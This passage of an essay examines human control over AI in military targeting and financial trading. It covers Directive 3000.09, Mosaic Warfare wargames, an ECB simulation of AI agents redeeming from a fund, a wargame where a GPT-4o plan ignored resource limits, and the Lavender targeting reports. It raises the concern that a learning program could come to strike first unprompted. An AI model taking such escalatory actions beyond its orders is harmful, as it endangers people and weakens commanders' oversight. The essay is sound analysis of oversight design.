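The main US policy on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A captain who writes, tests and activates a rule for Auto-Special exercises judgment before the engagement. Montgomery objects that the Pentagon has never made clear what counts as an appropriate level.

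The 2012 text also required a weapon to complete its engagements within a time that matched the commander's and operator's intentions. If it couldn't, it had to stop or request further human input. A revision in January 2023 kept the wording on judgement and added a limit on geographic area to the one on time. Like the SEC's rule on brokers' limits, the directive leaves others to set the actual numbers. It is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress and may have done so since 2023.

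The directive generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, which covers much of what Aegis and Patriot do. The exemption makes sense because these systems must react quickly, but their crews also have the least time to correct a mistake.

Hawley's experience suggests that a general requirement for human judgement can change very little. Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a similar rule requiring "positive human control", and in his view officials treated it as satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console. The limits on time and area are easier to check, but neither would have prevented the 2003 shootdowns, because both batteries fired within seconds and in the area they had orders to defend.

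## Plans for human command over machine execution, and AI's move into planning

The captain of an Aegis ship sets rules for defending that ship. Some military planners want to run whole operations in a similar way, with a commander setting tasks and limits, software assigning the forces, and machines doing much of the fighting. These plans are the closest military equivalent of a trading firm's division of labour. But software is also moving into the work that trading firms kept for people. Financial regulators are preparing for trading strategies devised by AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal on their own. Military staffs have begun using AI to draft plans.

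### A commander's tasks and the software's plan

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) gives the most detailed plan for human command over machine execution. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, devised the mosaic warfare concept and sponsored the study. The plan would replace a small part of today's US forces with many smaller, cheaper and often unmanned units that a commander could combine in different ways. A human staff would struggle to keep track of so many combinations during a battle, so the study proposes "human command and machine control".

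The commander decides on the overall approach, then enters into a computer an estimate of the enemy's strength and a list of tasks, each with a place, a time, a priority and an acceptable level of risk. The software works out which units can be contacted, and the commander chooses which of these to make available. The units then "bid" for tasks according to their distance, equipment and condition, much as a ride-hailing app finds a suitable driver nearby. The software combines the bids into complete plans, including the tactics. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again. Once units have their orders, they can carry on without constant contact.

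A commander might want a coastal radar out of action for two hours and accept the loss of drones but not of a ship. The software could offer one plan that uses six drones and a jammer, and another that uses a missile from a submarine. As with a parent order, anyone can compare the result with the task. But the software also chooses the forces and tactics, whereas at a trading firm a person chooses the algorithm and its settings.

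Clark and colleagues think people are better at flexible and creative thinking, while machines can quickly compare far more combinations. They say commanders today often spend most of their time working out how to attack particular targets, and would have more time for the campaign if software did this. They also worry that junior officers who lose contact with headquarters, and so have no planning staff, may make poor decisions or fall back on standard tactics that the enemy expects. The software would give each of these officers something like a staff.

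### Three wargames

The study tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. One team had conventional forces and planned in the usual way. The other had the smaller units and a simplified version of the control software. The two forces were about equal in overall capability. The teams with the software planned faster. Only they achieved their objective in the hardest game, an attack on a network of sensors and missiles in East Africa. They lost more units, but their losses cost less than a third as much as the conventional team's.

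The games can't show how much of this was due to the software, because the winning side also had different forces and more people. The designers assumed that engineers had already solved the main problems of logistics, communications, machine control and autonomy. The enemy mostly followed a script, so nobody was trying to deceive the software.

In the third game, the conventional team let subordinate units work out their own tactics, which narrowed the gap in the number of actions it could run at once. A team could therefore get some of the advantage by delegating to people. But as losses mounted, the team went back to planning tactics in detail, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth.

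The players' trust in the software is the most worrying result. They accepted most of its plans, generally without much questioning, even though it couldn't explain in detail how the forces would operate. They relied on the single score it gave each plan, although the score wasn't a true measure of the force's capability. Players who rejected a plan could not write their own. Clark and colleagues treat the quick acceptance as a sign that commanders can learn to trust such a system, but it looks at least as much like automation bias. They also list the lack of questioning as a caveat.

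They expect commanders to examine the software's plans closely at first and less closely as it builds a good record. That is sensible if the record comes from conditions like those of the next war. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system while preparing for heavy missile attacks, but then fought with many friendly aircraft overhead.

### Control before the attack

Militaries already make many of the main human decisions before the fighting. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that anyone studying human control of weapons should start with the targeting process, in which staffs select, check and approve targets. *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of an F-16 carrying GPS-guided bombs to attack a military compound that planners have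 chosen in advance. These bombs steer themselves to a set of coordinates, so people have to do most of the work of judging whether the compound is a proper target before the pilot releases them.

Even here, planning doesn't settle everything, because the situation around the compound can change while the aircraft is on its way. The mission therefore also includes a faster cycle of finding, tracking and assessing the target.

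Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have largely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control". Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, objects that nobody knows what this means in practice, and that it isn't the only or the best way to describe what people do. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that in many situations a state may lawfully use weapons that select targets without direct human input, if it follows targeting steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* adds that requiring an operator to authorise every attack would give up one of the main benefits of autonomy, which is not having to wait for a person to think.

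The Dutch version of this view places control with commanders at the planning stage, which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider too permissive. They also oppose any single formula for all weapons and uses, which seems right because the value of a decision made in advance depends on how much can change before the strike. Planners can study a fixed compound for days, but they can't know which vehicles a drone will meet during two hours of searching. A commander who launches the drone has therefore approved only a description of a target. That approval is worth more when the search is shorter and the area smaller.

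### What a subordinate does with a bad order

Armies already delegate execution through mission command, in which a commander says what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that US Army doctrine bases this on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. A commander who accepts that a captain will fight a battle out of sight might reasonably accept a machine doing so, although the comparison is weaker when the order turns out to be wrong.

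Suppose a captain has orders to destroy a bridge by six o'clock to stop enemy tanks from crossing, but finds that the tanks have already crossed and that friendly troops now need the bridge to escape. Because the captain knows the reason for the order, he or she will query it, or leave the bridge standing if the radio is down. A machine given only a location and a deadline will destroy the bridge. The program that sold futures in May 2010 similarly kept selling as the market collapsed, because its users had given it a selling rate but not the purpose of the sale.

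In Mosaic Warfare, the commander's estimate of enemy strength could cause this kind of error. If the estimate is half the true figure, the software will assign too few forces to every task, though each plan will match what the commander entered. A human staff officer might ask where the estimate came from.

Soldiers may follow a bad order without questioning it because they respect or fear whoever gave it. Software can also flag problems with an order. Citigroup's produced 711 warnings, but none could show that the sale was more than 7,000 times larger than the trader intended. A language model could be given the purpose of an order in plain words and told to look for conflicts between the two. That would make it a better subordinate than an execution algorithm, provided it raised the important conflicts and people didn't learn to click past them.

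Human initiative has its own problems. Wilcox and Metcalf ask what happens when a subordinate acting on initiative replaces the commander's goals, or needs reserves that a neighbouring unit is counting on. Software that tracks every unit might handle the competition for reserves better than a captain could. The commander must still decide whether a new goal is worth pursuing, which requires the subordinate to report what has changed.

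### Whether tactical AI stays tactical

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argues that restricting AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its effects on strategy. Commanders rely on information from lower levels to make decisions. Software that sorts this information influences those decisions through what it shows and leaves out.

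If a group of drones reports destroying 30 tanks, the commander may move the reserve to another part of the front. But if ten of those "tanks" were decoys, ten real ones may still threaten the sector the reserve left. Misidentifying the decoys was a tactical error, but it caused an operational mistake. Similarly, the choice of how to execute the 2010 sell order affected the whole market.

The US Marine Corps general Charles Krulak used the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose decisions on the spot have strategic consequences. Johnson expects that with AI, these leaders would also have to judge whether the software was reliable and when to adjust it. Johnson also expects live battlefield data to tempt generals to direct small units from far away. Junior officers would then get less practice making decisions alone, which they would need to do if jamming cut them off.

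Johnson connects this to a dilemma in Perrow's theory of accidents. Complex systems need people on the spot who can deal with surprises, while tightly coupled systems need central control for a fast, consistent response. An army that adds fast machines to a complicated battle needs both at once.

His argument is mostly theoretical, and it goes too far in claiming that tactical restrictions will do little. A corporal's mistake can also have strategic effects, and armies reduce that risk by limiting where soldiers may go and what they may shoot at. Limits on machines work the same way. But hundreds of machines may run the same software and make the same mistake on the same morning. Limiting each drone isn't enough to contain a shared mistake, so the commander also needs a limit on the whole force, just as a broker needs one on its total trading as well as on each order. Before moving a reserve,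 the commander also needs evidence from a source that doesn't use the drones' software, such as a reconnaissance crew.

Johnson also describes AI as static algorithms working from past data. That description fits language models less well, since they can take in new information and instructions during a task. This ability makes them more useful to a commander and makes armies more likely to use them above the tactical level.

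### AI agents that devise strategies

In finance, people had already handed part of strategy to machines. High-frequency programs choose their own trades, and Tyler Capital's machine-learning system was devising its own strategies by 2017. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks AI agents could soon make this much more common. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, she said that firms and regulators probably can't count on having a person approve everything an agent does.

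The remark covered agents that shop and make payments as well as those that trade. If it meant only child orders, it would describe what trading desks already do, since nobody there now approves those one by one. It matters more if agents also decide what to buy and why, because supervisors would then have no human decision to check a program's trades against.

Breeden is concerned that agents responding to the same prompts or events could worsen price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted. Regulators would have to assess whether the system as a whole can detect and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The Bank is studying whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. It is also considering market-wide guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. These would go beyond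 the kill switches that EU law requires of individual firms.

The speech was a change of tone, as Euronext reported that officials had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. A parliamentary committee had earlier accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. In April the Bank disagreed, saying it was already running simulations of herding, in which many agents do the same thing at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

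Breeden says that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The available survey, which the Bank and the FCA reported in November 2024, is consistent with this. It found that 55 percent of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. However, the survey covered insurers and banks as well as trading firms, and it was done before most firms had access to capable agents.

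### A simulated run on a fund

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents might behave together. Their simulation covers withdrawals from a fund, not trading. Each agent owns shares in a mutual fund and decides, without human help, whether to redeem them for cash. If the fund's investments are bad enough, it fails whatever the investors do. If they are good enough, it survives even if everyone leaves, so nobody has a reason to leave. In between, staying makes sense only if enough others stay.

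They compared two kinds of AI. The Q-learning agents learned by trial and error, as some trading algorithms do, and all of them redeemed even when the fund was sound. The large language models reasoned from a written description of the situation. None of them redeemed when the fund was sound, but in the middle range they made different choices from one another despite identical instructions.

The researchers explain the Q-learning agents' behaviour by the "hot stove effect", after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on any stove again. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Redeeming always pays 1. Staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1.6 on average and is the better choice. After each round, the agent updates its estimate of what staying is worth:

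new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (payoff − old estimate)

If an agent has the correct estimate of 1.6 and the fund then fails once, its estimate falls to 0.8 and redeeming looks better. The agent won't find out that its first estimate was correct unless it tries staying again. When many agents learn this way, they can all end up redeeming from a sound fund.

The language models had trouble in the middle range because economic theory allows two outcomes there, and their instructions did not specify which to expect. When the researchers gave each model private, slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' expectations became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learning agents did not respond to this information.

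Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as one possible safeguard but report no test of them. We also can't estimate from a stylised game how often real agents would start a run. The game is useful because it showed two kinds of AI with the same goal failing in different ways in the same situation. A regulator or general who has tested one kind should not assume that another will behave like it.

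The hot stove effect could be dangerous in a military program that learns from simulated battles. If waiting sometimes leads to a devastating surprise attack, while striking first gives a modest but certain result, the program may learn to strike first even in mild crises, without anyone instructing it to be aggressive. Designers could test for this by running the program in scenarios where waiting is clearly better.

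### AI on the planning staff

The US Army is already teaching officers to plan with AI. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes how students at the college met in November 2025 to check an AI system's predictions of how an enemy would react in an exercise. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) draws on work at the same college to argue for using language models in the Army's standard planning process. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that AI made wargames faster, helped staffs explore many more options, and improved their grasp of doctrine.

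A staff that looks at ten options instead of three may well find a better one. But it has less time to examine each, and may miss mistakes in the extra ones. Wilcox and Metcalf describe such a case from a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025.

The team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the players from using it at the start because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as they were allowed to, the players asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players discovered this about half an hour into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

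Wilcox and Metcalf blame automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The players had half an hour, far longer than the ten seconds a Patriot crew had in 2003, but they spent it working from the wrong plan. A simple calculation of fuel, ammunition and transport might have caught the error before they began.

Their other example is less convincing. In an exercise on 1 July 2025, students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, which suggests that they used their own judgement. But neither the students nor the AI considered Taiwan, and the facilitator had to point this out. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models by their nature cannot reason about situations without precedent. However, the students missed Taiwan too, and the facilitator noticed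 the omission partly because earlier classes had mentioned it.

They call their own evidence anecdotal. It is also ageing quickly, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Breeden notes that by that year the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every four months. Models that improve at software may not improve at military judgement, but one exercise with an old model can't show that its weaknesses are permanent. The anchoring could persist even if models improve, because people have even more reason to accept the first answer from a system that is usually right.

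Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* recommends that the Pentagon first use agents for limited staff tasks of this kind, such as developing and comparing plans, and test the agents rigorously. The company sells such systems, so it benefits if the Pentagon agrees, but its advice to test them is still sound, as the July game shows.

### Software that suggests targets

AI also helps armed forces find targets, and human review of those targets may be very short. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

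If the officer's account is accurate, a person approved each attack but exercised very little judgement. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At 15 minutes each, 50 officers would need about 23 days. An army willing to assign the people and wait could therefore have reviewed the names much more carefully, although 15 minutes may still be too little to establish who someone is.

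A rule that a person must approve every strike would not have changed this. A rule could instead require reviewers to see the underlying evidence and record a reason for their decision. It could also limit how many targets each person may approve in an hour, similar to a trading firm's cap on orders per second but applied to people.

### People keep the final decision

Trading firms automated execution before strategy. Programs first matched and placed orders, then chose some of the trades, and may now begin to devise strategies. Armed forces have followed the same sequence in air defence, where machines have been able to fire without approval since the 1980s. For attacks, they are moving closer to the reverse sequence, with software helping to plan operations and suggest targets while people usually still decide whether to fire.

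| Work | In trading | In armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Programs place and time nearly all child orders | Some defensive systems fire automatically; people usually approve attacks |
| Choosing trades or targets | High-frequency programs choose; at many funds, managers still do | Software suggests targets and people approve them |
| Planning | AI mostly helps with research; agents may devise strategies | Staffs use language models in exercises to draft and test plans |
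| Aims and acceptable risk | People | People |

The reverse order, in which software plans and people decide when to fire, is appealing because execution mistakes are more serious in combat, where a bad shot can kill a crew, than in trading, where a bad child order costs a fraction of a cent per share. A bad plan does no harm until somebody acts on it, so letting software write the first draft seems safe. Much of a staff's work also consists of documents, which language models handle better than moving vehicles. In the United States, though, people keep the decision to fire largely as a matter of practice, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

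*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* predicts that automation will change how forces observe, orient and act, but that decisions will still need a person. But Boyd, who devised the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, thought that orientation shaped all the other steps, including the decision. If software has gathered the reports, interpreted them and drafted the options, the person deciding may have to rely almost entirely on the software's interpretation of the situation.

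Wilcox and Metcalf illustrate this with an invented scene. A tired officer receives a software alert that hostile drones are over the Baltic, and she has 60 seconds to authorise an attack. The software has already drafted the strike orders and filled in a notice to NATO. Jamming has cut off the ground unit that could verify the alert. She has full authority to refuse, but everything she knows about the threat comes from the software.

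Checking a program against its parent order works because a person decided on that order separately. If one AI system drafts the campaign plan and derives the targets from it, comparing the two shows only that they are consistent, since an error in the plan will carry over to the targets. The person approving a strike then needs something else to check the targets against, as the Citigroup trader had in the client's original trade.

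Planning usually leaves more time to find such errors. A staff that spends two days on a plan can check it more thoroughly than a battery crew can check a radar track. But commanders may use AI to cut the two days to two hours and leave the checking to whoever approves the shots. A planning error can also affect hundreds of engagements, and each crew will see only its own engagements.

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that officers think a problem through before asking an AI about it, and that they stop using the AI whenever they no longer understand the plan well enough to explain it themselves. Officers under pressure may skip both steps unless the procedure enforces them. Before anyone opens the software, a staff could write down the aim, the resources and the actions it rules out. Officers who haven't yet seen the AI's plan could then check it against that record. In exercises, the organisers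 could add serious errors to some plans and count how many the staff found before issuing orders.
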